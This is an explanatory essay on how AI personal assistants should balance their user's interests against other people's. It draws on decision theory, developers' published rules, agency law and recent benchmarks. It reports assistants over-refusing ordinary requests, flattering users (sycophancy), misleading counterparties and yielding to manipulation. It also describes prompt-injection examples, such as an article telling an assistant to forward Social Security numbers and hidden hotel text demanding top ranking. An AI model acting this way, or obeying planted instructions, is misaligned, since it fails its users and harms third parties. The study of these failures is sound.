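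Harsanyi showed that the decision-maker's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

In rough outline, the third assumption means that the decision-maker's ranking can depend only on the members' utilities. Under expected utility, each member and the decision-maker value a coin toss between options A and B exactly halfway between A and B. So whenever every member's utility moves halfway from one option to another, W must move halfway too. Only a straight-line formula does this in every case, and such a formula is a weighted sum (plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking).

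*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later economists supplied sound ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that a decision-maker's preferences stay close to a weighted sum when they only slightly violate conditions like the third one.

The theorem supports the form of the rule but doesn't determine the weights, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes may be chosen arbitrarily. Giving Maya's colleagues one tenth of her weight satisfies the three assumptions as well as giving them equal weight does. Harsanyi separately argued that an "impersonal" agent should use equal weights, but according to Russell he meant this as a guide for public decisions and didn't expect individuals to be so selfless. An assistant that works for Maya is hardly impersonal, so an advocate of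 impartial assistants needs a further argument.

Harsanyi's theorem also relies on the unstated assumption that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. Russell gives the example of Alice, who is sure it will rain and wants to go to the cinema, and Bob, who is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Robbie, who is looking after them, can please both by promising the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, because each child expects to get their way. In effect, Robbie has promised to give more weight to whichever child turns out to be right. If Alice had put the chance of rain at 80% and Bob had put it at 20%, and they started with equal weights, then Alice's wishes would count four times as much as Bob's if it rained. It would be odd to treat colleagues this way, because they don't expect to lose influence for misjudging something like the traffic.

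A third difficulty is fairness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces a long debate about it to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. Suppose one of two colleagues has to take a late call, which would be equally bad for either of them. The sum of their utilities is the same whether the assistant picks one of them or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but a decision-maker who follows expected utility can't prefer it to both of its possible outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that even people who accept Harsanyi's ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

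### Intense and spiteful preferences

When an assistant adds up everyone's interests, one person can dominate the total. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much more pleasure from everything than other people do that a utilitarian would have to give the monster nearly all the resources. The office equivalent would be a colleague who loses 30 whenever a meeting starts before noon. If assistants gave other people's interests a weight of 1, every assistant in the office would have to plan around that colleague.

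Such a colleague might be exaggerating. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell notes that people could pretend to be utility monsters to get a larger share, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) finds a similar incentive to misrepresent preferences whenever one machine serves several people. But the loss could also be real. Someone whose medication makes mornings very hard may lose far more from an early meeting than anyone else, and an assistant that capped the weight of any one person's interests would treat that colleague badly.

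Spite raises a different problem because it can count as part of the user's gain. Suppose only 1 of the 6 points Maya gets from a 4 p.m. meeting comes from convenience, and the other 5 from knowing a rival will have to miss it. If the assistant counts all 6, it picks 4 p.m. at any weight below one third. If it ignores the spite, 11 a.m. is better at every weight, by 4 points to 1 even before it counts the colleagues. Harsanyi proposed leaving out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help hurt another.

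Russell thinks this is reasonable for sadism but is less sure about envy and pride. Both are far more common than sadism but work much like it mathematically, since an envious person gains when someone else loses. They are also hard to separate from other motives. A user who cares a lot about a colleague but also envies that colleague may behave just like one who cares a little and feels no envy. Russell adds that some pride may be necessary for self-respect.

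### Small harms across many users

An action that does others very little harm can still be a problem if millions of assistants do it. Scale alone doesn't change whether a weighted sum of benefits and harms is positive. If a booking benefits the user by 1 and harms a restaurant by 0.2, a million bookings add up to 1,000,000 in benefit and 200,000 in harm. The sum goes wrong when assistants round the 0.2 down to 0, or when the harm grows faster than the number of users. A restaurant can easily absorb one cancelled table, but it may lose money if forty are cancelled on the same evening.

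Gabriel and colleagues warn that developers may favour users over non-users, especially when the harm is spread thinly across many people. They also describe a less visible harm. If people with assistants find it easier to schedule meetings with one another, they may start to leave out colleagues who don't have one.

Pure loyalty can even hurt the users it is meant to serve. Suppose Maya and her three colleagues each have an assistant, and each in turn asks for a move like hers, with the losses spread evenly. If all four assistants choose the equivalent of 4 p.m., each person gains 6 once and loses 8/3 three times, ending up 2 points worse off than if nobody had moved anything. If they all choose the equivalent of 11 a.m., each person gains 4 and loses 2, ending up 2 points better off. But Maya would do best if hers were the only purely loyal assistant, because she would end up 4 points better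 off. Gabriel and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each person can gain by defecting.

One solution is to judge an action by what would happen if everyone did it. Using mathematical models of evolution, Alger and Weibull (2016) found that natural selection favours people who combine self-interest with roughly this kind of morality. The test suits assistants particularly well because, when a developer gives the same rule to millions of copies, the hypothetical result is close to what will actually happen.

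Assistants may be poor at predicting the combined effect of their choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The agents failed because they all reasoned alike. They served their own users badly too, so the problem wasn't too much loyalty, and giving more weight to other people's interests wouldn't necessarily have helped.

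### Promises, consent and rights

Daniel has already moved his call once to suit Maya. Suppose she also promised not to move it again. If the gains and losses are the same as before, the weighted sum is the same whether or not she made the promise. The assistant could add Daniel's annoyance at a broken promise to his loss, but then a promise he had forgotten would add nothing to the sum.

Consent is also hard to account for by weighing gains against losses. A colleague who volunteers for a late meeting may lose as much of the evening as one whose meeting the assistant moved without asking, but only the colleague who wasn't asked has grounds to complain. And if the assistant could get a better table by telling the restaurant about Priya's medical history, the four diners might gain more than Priya would lose, but most people would say that Maya had no right to use the information that way.

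Gabriel and colleagues conclude that weighing interests may be the wrong approach in such cases. People have rights, including a right to privacy, and an assistant should respect these rather than treat them as one more factor to weigh.

Russell ultimately judges actions by their consequences, but he also recommends rules. He cites Mill's example of sailors, who take an almanac of precalculated star positions instead of working them out at sea. A machine with limited time and knowledge may produce better results by keeping promises and telling the truth than by working out each case afresh. Russell would also give some, but not infinite, weight to the distress people feel when someone breaks a rule they believe in.

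For an ordinary assistant, the two views lead to much the same design, with firm rules about promises, honesty and private information. They differ on whether a large enough benefit could justify breaking a rule. Moving a meeting rarely produces a benefit that large, and if an assistant estimates that it would, the estimate is probably wrong.

### The user's own concern for others

Perhaps the assistant doesn't need to set its own weight for other people's interests, because its user already cares about other people. Aguirre and colleagues give this answer to Russell's story about the delayed plane. They argue that true loyalty means following the user's values and manners as well as the user's convenience, so a loyal assistant would consider others because its user would. Simple assistants could have this consideration built in, while more advanced ones could let users adjust the weight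 or could learn it from their decisions. If a request seemed to go against the user's own conscience, the assistant could ask the user to reconsider.

Users often really do care about other people. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi rejects the idea that people help others only for their own pleasure. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy. Harsanyi also distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Maya may want 4 p.m. only because she doesn't know about the children who need to be picked up. If the assistant tells her, she may choose 11 a.m. even if its software gives no weight to other people's interests.

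Russell expresses this concern as a caring factor. In a world of two people, Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a factor times Bob's well-being, and Bob's works the same way:

U(Alice) = A + c × B
U(Bob) = B + d × A

Here A and B are Alice's and Bob's well-being, c is how much Alice cares about Bob, and d is how much Bob cares about Alice. If Maya's 6 and 4 measure only her own convenience, and her caring factor for her colleagues is 0.4, then 4 p.m. is worth 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 to her and 11 a.m. is worth 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, so a purely loyal assistant would pick 11 a.m.

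If the assistant also applied a weight of 1, the colleagues' losses would count 1.4 times as much as Maya's, which is more than impartiality requires. Impartial machines face a related problem. Adding Alice's and Bob's utilities gives

(1 + d) × A + (1 + c) × B

If Alice is selfish (c = 0) and Bob cares about her (d = 0.5), her well-being counts for 1.5 and his for 1, which gives Bob less weight for being kinder. Russell replies that Bob doesn't mind in this model, much as a parent doesn't mind putting a newborn first, but accepts that a different model would be needed if Bob resented the result.

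Relying on the user's concern for others works best for people the user knows and likes. It gives little protection to strangers, such as the next patient on a clinic's waiting list, whom Maya will never meet. It can harm rivals, for whom her caring factor may be negative. This approach also depends on what the assistant can learn from her past behaviour. If she has always protected her manager's afternoons because she felt she had to, the assistant may conclude that she cares more about her manager than about the junior colleague whose meetings she moves freely.

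A user's past consideration for others may also have had other causes. Gabriel and colleagues observe that assistants give people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the social norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain them. Maya may have avoided asking Daniel to move his call again because it was embarrassing. Embarrassment won't stop her assistant from asking, and she may not see the message it sends.

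This is the best reason for the required minimum that Aguirre and colleagues suggest. To avoid counting losses twice, the assistant could use the higher of the minimum and the user's own caring factor. With a minimum of 0.5, it would choose 11 a.m. for Maya whether her factor was 0.4 or 0, and a more generous user could still give other people more weight. The minimum would have to be outside the user's control, because the people most likely to lower it are those whose assistants need it most. Aguirre and colleagues concede that an assistant that takes its values from its user does nothing to restrain unscrupulous users. Whoever sets the minimum would decide how much weight Daniel's evening gets, and at present that is mostly the developer, within legal limits.

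## What do developers' rules and the law require?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how they want their models to behave, and each company trains its models on its own document. Both documents leave most of the weighing of users' interests against other people's to the model's judgement, and neither gives other people's interests a numerical weight. They set different limits on what a model may do to other people for its user.

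### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution for the Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users, so Maya would be one of three principals. Claude should consider other people's interests, but those people have no authority over it. If Daniel writes, "Have your assistant confirm Friday at nine," Claude should treat this as information about what Daniel wants and leave the decision to Maya.

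In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Suppose Maya's assistant is asking a hotel for a late checkout. It can keep quiet about the fact that she would pay $40 for one, but it can't falsely claim that a rival hotel offered her one for free.

Claude's standard of honesty is higher than most people's. It shouldn't tell even white lies, such as saying it loves a gift it dislikes, although it may keep its opinions to itself. One reason Askell and Carlsmith give is that, because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

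For other kinds of harm, they give Claude a list of factors to weigh, including how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether those people consented. They also hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions, and when it causes harm directly rather than helping someone else cause it. Claude would therefore need a better reason to move Daniel's call on its own initiative than to move it because Maya asked.

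Ethics generally comes before helpfulness in the constitution, but Askell and Carlsmith also count excessive caution as a real failure. Their examples include refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms, moralizing when nobody asked, and checking in more than a simple task requires. Claude could mention once that a five o'clock call would cut into Daniel's evening, but it shouldn't lecture Maya about it.

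### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released a major revision of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), set out a chain of command with five levels: root rules that nobody could override, then OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context could override. Text from any other source, such as an email or a web page, had no authority unless someone higher in the chain granted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

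In the 2025 version, third parties mattered in two main ways. The assistant was to consider their likely goals and preferences when interpreting an instruction, and to prefer methods that caused little disruption to users and non-users. If Maya said "sort out the clash" and two solutions suited her equally well, the assistant therefore had a reason to choose the one easier for Daniel.

OpenAI also required the user and the assistant to agree on the scope of a task. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant confirms the dates, the hotel's location, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The assistant may not go beyond the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It also may not message a colleague on its own to settle a dispute when the user has only asked for advice. This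 rule protects the user from surprises and the colleague from uninvited intervention by the assistant.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds "care" as one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it as attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. The model should also account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed.

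Other changes may weaken the protection of third parties. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports that, according to a Claude model, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also told the assistant to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness unless there was evidence otherwise. This resembles the proposal that an assistant should consider other people because its user would. Mowshowitz objects that the revision removed material on kindness and cut back a section on loving humanity, as if these were matters of style.

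The new version does tell the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences they've overlooked. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can point this out and then leave the decision to the user. Maya's assistant could tell her that two colleagues have to collect their children at four. But if she still wants the meeting at four, the assistant shouldn't overrule her because it predicts that she'll be sorry.

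### An invented excuse

Suppose Maya agreed to lunch with a colleague, Tom, but no longer feels like going. She tells her assistant, "Cancel on Tom and make up an excuse." The assistant could do this in several ways, and the two companies' rules seem to lead to different results.

| What the assistant does | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a made-up excuse for Maya to send | Probably allowed | Allowed |
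| Tells Tom itself that Maya has a dentist's appointment | Not allowed | Probably allowed |
| Tells Tom that Maya can't come, without giving a reason | Allowed | Allowed |

Askell and Carlsmith apply their honesty rules to what Claude itself sincerely asserts. If Maya sends the draft, she is the one lying, so Claude has to consider whether helping her would do much harm. A lie about a dental appointment normally wouldn't. But if Claude phones Tom and gives him the same excuse, Claude is lying to him, and Maya's permission doesn't change that.

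In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed deception among the high-risk activities that an assistant must avoid unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize them. Maya's request gives that authorization. The 2026 revision probably leads to the same result, because most of its rules are still defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The values of honesty and care give the model a reason to suggest a truthful message first.

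An assistant that writes from Maya's email account falls between the first two rows. The words appear to be hers, but she may never read them. If Tom replies to ask how the appointment went, the assistant has to invent more details or admit that there was no appointment, and the made-up appointment starts to look much more like the assistant's own lie.

Tom has some reason to want Anthropic's rule. If he knows that assistants lie when their users ask them to, a message saying that Maya is ill is weaker evidence that she is. Many users would still find the rule fussy, since a human secretary might tell Tom the same lie without hesitating.

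The third option usually avoids the problem. Leaving out a reason isn't the same as inventing one, and sometimes the assistant has to leave it out. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports another example from the new Model Spec, in which a user wants to ask colleagues to change restaurants and the message must not mention the pregnancy she told ChatGPT about earlier.

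These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way, and experiments are needed to find out how the models treat counterparties in practice. The companies can also change the rules whenever they like, and Tom and Daniel aren't parties to them.

### The law of agency

Under American common law, a person who acts on someone else's behalf (an agent) owes duties to the person they act for (the principal). The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes these duties. The agent must act with the care and skill normal for such work, stay within the authority the principal has given, and keep the principal's confidential information from being used for anyone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the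 job. An agent who takes a secret commission from a hotel breaches this duty and may have to hand the money over to the principal.

Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. Suppose Maya tells a restaurant that her human assistant, Ben, handles her bookings. She privately tells Ben not to agree to any deposit above $100, but he agrees to $200. The restaurant can normally hold Maya to the booking, because her own words gave it good reason to believe that Ben had the authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Maya can then seek to recover her loss from Ben, who broke her instructions.

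Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare these rules with the way computer scientists think about agents. They find a close match on incomplete instructions. An employee has implied authority to take the steps a task reasonably requires, even if the employer didn't list them, and AI researchers face much the same problem when they try to make a system do what its user meant. The match is poorer on loyalty, disclosure and third parties, which are central to agency law but which computer scientists have given much less attention.

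This body of law is hard to apply to software, which isn't a legal person and so can't consent to be Maya's agent, owe her a duty or pay damages. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This works fairly well for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. If Maya's assistant books a room within its permissions, she normally has to pay even if she never saw the booking.

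It works less well when something goes wrong. If an assistant program accepts the $200 deposit, the restaurant may still be able to hold Maya to it, but she can't recover the money from the program as she could from Ben. She would have to pursue the company that made the assistant, and its terms of service may limit what she can claim.

A third party harmed by Maya's software may have a weaker claim than one harmed in the same way by Ben. An employer is generally liable for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer was careful, and the victim can also sue the employee. When a tool causes the harm, the victim usually has to show that the user was careless or that the product was defective.

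### The provider's own interests

A software assistant's conflicts of interest come from the companies behind it. Aguirre and colleagues proposed the idea of AI loyalty in 2020 largely to address these conflicts. They call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimize conflicts of interest, disclose the ones that remain, and put users' interests first. They discuss ways to encourage such systems, from market competition to strict regulation.

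Suppose one Boston hotel is worth 8 to Maya and another is worth 7, but the second pays the assistant's provider a commission worth 2. If the provider ranks hotels by

score = value to the user + k × commission

where k is the weight on its own income, the second hotel comes first whenever k is above one half. Maya loses only 1 point, which she is unlikely to notice, since the second hotel is perfectly good. The first hotel loses a booking despite making her the better offer. Disloyalty to a user can thus harm third parties too, and a loyal assistant would treat both Maya and the first hotel better.

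In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out one form of this conflict by barring the assistant from pursuing revenue or upselling for the company as a goal. For example, if a user with little money and modest needs asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should explain that the free plan may well be enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

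The businesses that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In another example from the 2025 Model Spec, a shop called Acme tells its assistant not to mention other shops and to steer customers back to Acme's products. The assistant is supposed to comply, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know such instructions exist and that the developer may have different goals from them. Acme's customers can probably guess that its assistant favours Acme's products, but Maya would find it harder to tell if a travel company's "personal assistant" had hidden instructions to favour its partner hotels.

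Anthropic also lets operators restrict what Claude does, but Askell and Carlsmith say operators may not turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it is serving. By default, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. But a user who gets a slightly worse hotel rather than a refusal has no reason to look elsewhere.

Sellers can also try to influence an assistant without the provider's help. A hotel could hide a line of text on its web page that instructs AI agents to rank the hotel first. Under OpenAI's chain of command, such text has no authority. In one example from the 2025 version, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary, point out the suspicious line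 and not act on it. An instruction to favour a hotel is harder to catch, because the resulting recommendation can look normal.

### Why user control doesn't protect other people

Developers often respond to worries about assistants by giving users more control. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how users define what an agent may do on its own. These controls can keep an assistant from acting against its user's wishes, but they don't help when the user wants or doesn't mind the harm to others.

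Suppose Maya can't decide where to eat in Boston, so her assistant books tables at three restaurants and she cancels two an hour before dinner. Keeping her options open is worth 3 to her, and each restaurant she cancels on loses 4. The assistant shows her every booking, asks for her approval and lets her cancel at any time. If she considers only herself, she still approves, because she gains 3 and the restaurants lose the 8. She will refuse only if her caring factor, the weight she gives the restaurants' losses relative to her own gain, is above 3/8.

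*Delegation Rights* recommends an extra confirmation, which could draw Maya's attention to the restaurants' losses, but the decision would still be hers. Her right to withdraw permission at any time can even add to the harm, because the restaurants lose more the later she withdraws it.

Someone other than Maya has to protect the restaurants. The developer could forbid duplicate bookings, the restaurants could refuse bookings from agents, or the law could make Maya or the developer pay for the loss. Restaurants can also charge for no-shows. A fee worth 4 at each restaurant would turn Maya's gain of 3 into a loss of 5. But if the restaurants collected only one fee in ten, the expected charge would be 0.8 and she would still gain 2.2.

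### What third parties can claim

A company can't easily blame its software for misinforming a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The case was a small claim against a business, so it doesn't settle what a private user owes when a personal assistant misinforms someone.

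A California law, AB 316, has barred a similar excuse since January 1, 2026. People and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The victim also needs grounds to sue, which many of the people Maya's assistant affects wouldn't have.

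| Who is affected | Loss | Possible claim | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Part of an evening | Usually none | The law doesn't normally compensate people for an inconvenient meeting |
| A restaurant | An empty table | A no-show fee, or damages for breach of contract | A lawsuit would be worth far less than it would cost |
| Priya | An allergic reaction | Negligence or product liability | She has to show that the assistant's mistake caused it, and the restaurant may share the blame |

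Priya's position may improve in Europe. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly counts software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without having bought it or proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Daniel couldn't use it at all, and a restaurant couldn't use it to recover the money it lost on an empty table.

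People can't object to an assistant's decision unless they know about it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Daniel would then know that software had written to him, but not that Maya was also free on Friday morning, or that her assistant had chosen his evening because it gave his time no weight. One modest remedy would be to include a way to reach Maya herself in every such message, so that Daniel could tell her he has already moved the call once.

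## Do today's assistants favour their user too little or too much?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that assistants favour their user too little in some situations and too much in others. They often concede too easily in negotiations. But they also tend to side with the user against someone who isn't in the conversation, and they sometimes mislead a counterparty for the user's benefit.

### Giving way in negotiations

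Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, tests how well an assistant represents its user in two kinds of negotiation. In one kind, calendar scheduling, another person's agent asks for a meeting. The assistant knows how much its user values each time slot, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other person's values are the reverse, so the best slot for one is the worst for the other. The first request always clashes with something in the user's calendar, but both people are free in at least three other slots.

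In the marketplace tasks, the assistant buys a product. It knows the most its user would pay, while the seller has a lower limit that the assistant can't see. The seller always opens above the user's maximum, so the assistant has to bargain.

Microsoft measures the result by outcome optimality, the share of the available value that the assistant wins for its user:

outcome optimality = (value of the result − value of the worst agreement) / (value of the best agreement − value of the worst agreement)

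Suppose Maya and Daniel are both free at ten, one and four, and Maya values these times at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A call at one o'clock scores (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63. If Maya would pay up to $300 for a suitcase and the seller would accept as little as $200, a price of $290 scores 0.1.

A second measure, due diligence, separates skill from luck, since an assistant that accepts the first offer may get a good one by chance. Microsoft wrote a simple program that acts as a competent representative would. It checks the relevant information first, opens with the user's favourite option and concedes only when better options have failed. Due diligence is the share of the assistant's decisions that match the program's.

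Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, always against the same opponent. The models completed nearly every task, but their calendar results averaged below 0.5 and their marketplace results were close to 0, meaning users paid nearly the maximum they were willing to pay. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of its marketplace tasks. The other three bargained diligently in roughly 90% of theirs but still got poor prices.

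Explicit instructions to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped, but not enough. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1 barely changed.

The calendar failures were milder than the marketplace ones. The models were diligent and scored at least 0.5 in more than half of the calendar tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90% of them. Since the average score was still below 0.5, many of these good scores must have been only just above the threshold. When the other agent tried to manipulate the assistant in the calendar tasks, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more than occasionally, and the other models' results fell substantially.

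Other work also suggests that assistants favour their user too little. Microsoft researchers had earlier built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Microsoft reports that agents there accepted the first proposal up to 93% of the time without exploring alternatives. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites research in which models negotiating with people conceded where a human would have held out. A completed deal is therefore weak evidence that an assistant represented its user well, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) also concludes.

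### When giving way is right

Outcome optimality counts every concession as a loss. If Daniel values the three times at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the reverse of Maya's values, her assistant gets a perfect score only by booking the time that suits Daniel worst. It gets no credit for considering that he has already moved the call once. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing too hard for a meeting time with a senior executive may damage a valuable relationship, and that compromise is sometimes the right outcome.

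This objection is convincing for the calendar but much less so for the marketplace. An assistant that treated a colleague fairly might split the difference, which would score about 0.5, but fairness would not explain giving a seller nearly the whole gain from a sale.

The weighted sum gives the same result. Every dollar off the price transfers a dollar from the seller to Maya. An assistant should therefore keep bargaining if it gives the seller any weight below 1, and be indifferent to the price if the weight is exactly 1. One that agrees to nearly the maximum price behaves as if the seller counted for more than Maya, even if it is just bad at bargaining.

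A careless concession may not help other people either. In one calendar task, GPT-4.1 accepted the other agent's first proposed time without checking whether its user was free. This double-booked the user, which is also bad for whoever was expecting them at the other meeting.

The benchmark doesn't test what Maya and Daniel need most from their assistants, which is finding times that both people like. Microsoft made the preferences of the two people in the benchmark exact opposites, so there are no such times to find.

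### Leaking, giving in and refusing too much

An assistant can also fail its user by giving away secrets, or by guarding them so closely that it becomes useless. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* introduced PrincipalBench, which covers six kinds of failure. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to sell her old laptop for $600. She would accept $450 and is in a hurry, but she doesn't want buyers to know either fact.

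| Failure | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Leaking | The assistant tells a buyer that Maya would take $450 |
| Giving in | It accepts $420 because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Weakening her position | It says she is keen to sell, without naming a price |
| Leaking in writing | It keeps quiet in the chat but writes "will take $450" in the advertisement |
| Exposing someone else | It names the colleague who owned the laptop before her and asked not to be mentioned |
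| Over-refusal | Maya asks for a summary of her own notes on the sale, and it refuses because they are confidential |

Li and Shi ran 13 models through 36 scenarios, each with three sets of instructions, and repeated the whole test five times. A language model played the counterparty, and other language models judged whether the agent had harmed the party it represented. The judges found harm in at most 19.5% of runs for nine of the models. The rates for the other four were 46% for GLM-4.6, 53.6% for GPT-5-mini, 71.1% for GPT-5 and 75.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

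These three models leaked in only 3% of runs but over-refused in 67%, while the nine better models leaked in 12% and over-refused in 14%. The 36 scenarios came from a set that deliberately included many ordinary requests from the principal, which makes a cautious model look worse. But the gap was just as wide on 24 new scenarios with a more even mix, where GPT-5's over-refusal rate rose to 93%. Li and Shi didn't check whether these models also over-refuse with a single user, so the cause may be general caution rather than confusion about whom they serve.

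Li and Shi tried two remedies. The first was a set of seven rules in the agent's instructions. For example, the agent should treat a counterparty's urgency as a negotiating tactic, refuse without revealing what kind of information it is protecting, and never make an offer right at its principal's limit. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's harm rate from 25% to 12%, but the three over-refusing models either did not improve or got worse.

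The second remedy was to train small models to imitate a larger one that was following the rules. Further rounds of training mostly reduced one kind of failure while increasing another. Between the first and third rounds, a small Llama model's over-refusals fell from 25 to 15 out of 108 runs, but its leaks rose from 3 to 7. Reinforcement learning and more training data didn't remove the trade-off either, and Li and Shi conclude that it is a structural limit.

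An assistant that refuses suspicious requests faces a trade-off like a spam filter's. Suppose it receives 50 legitimate requests and 50 attempts to extract secrets. A strict threshold might block 48 of the attempts but also 20 legitimate requests, while a looser one might block only 5 legitimate requests but let 10 attempts through. Changing the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, but getting better at telling the requests apart can reduce both.

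One of Li and Shi's own results suggests that such improvement is possible. The seven rules had caused some agents to mistake their principal for the counterparty. In 12 test cases designed to trigger this mistake, labelling each message with who the agent was talking to cut over-refusals from nine to three without making leaks more likely. The label mostly fixed a problem the rules had caused, but the result suggests that the limit depends partly on what the assistant knows about who is asking.

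### Training an assistant to bargain

Researchers at Microsoft also tried training. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced SocialRL, which trains a small model by reinforcement learning on six kinds of negotiation. Two are adapted from SocialReasoning-Bench. The others include haggling over second-hand goods, dividing a set of items, and negotiating a job contract.

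The model receives a single reward at the end of each negotiation. For a buyer, it is

reward = (highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

where the highest price is the buyer's limit and the lowest is the seller's. The seller's reward is 1 minus this, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The calendar reward is simply outcome optimality. For job contracts, the reward rises fastest around a deal that is fair to both sides, but a better deal for the agent always earns more. None of the rewards includes a term for honesty.

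| Model | Calendar | Marketplace | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Six copies, each trained on one kind of negotiation | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| One copy trained on all six in turn | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Training made a model with 4 billion parameters about as good a negotiator as GPT-4.1. Part of the change was that it more often left itself room to concede. As a buyer, it made 78% of its first offers below its target price, up from 3% before training.

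However, these marketplace scores aren't comparable with Microsoft's earlier ones. GPT-4.1 scores 0.80 here but scored close to 0 in SocialReasoning-Bench, so the adapted version seems to be much easier. A high score on it doesn't show that training would solve the original problem.

The skills also didn't always carry over from one task to another. A copy trained only on the calendar tasks got worse at job contracts, with its score falling from 0.48 to 0.31. The two sides of a job contract usually care about different things, so a good negotiator might give up a little salary for more holiday. Competing for a single time slot doesn't teach this, and may even discourage it. For Maya and Daniel, finding a trade is probably a more useful skill than holding out.

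### Disputes with an absent person

A counterparty can argue back, but an assistant advising on a personal dispute usually has only the user's account. Suppose Maya moved Daniel's call an hour before it was due to start, he replied curtly, and she asks her assistant whether she did anything wrong.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it with posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. When the forum had blamed the poster, eight models cleared the poster 42% of the time on average. In one case, the poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

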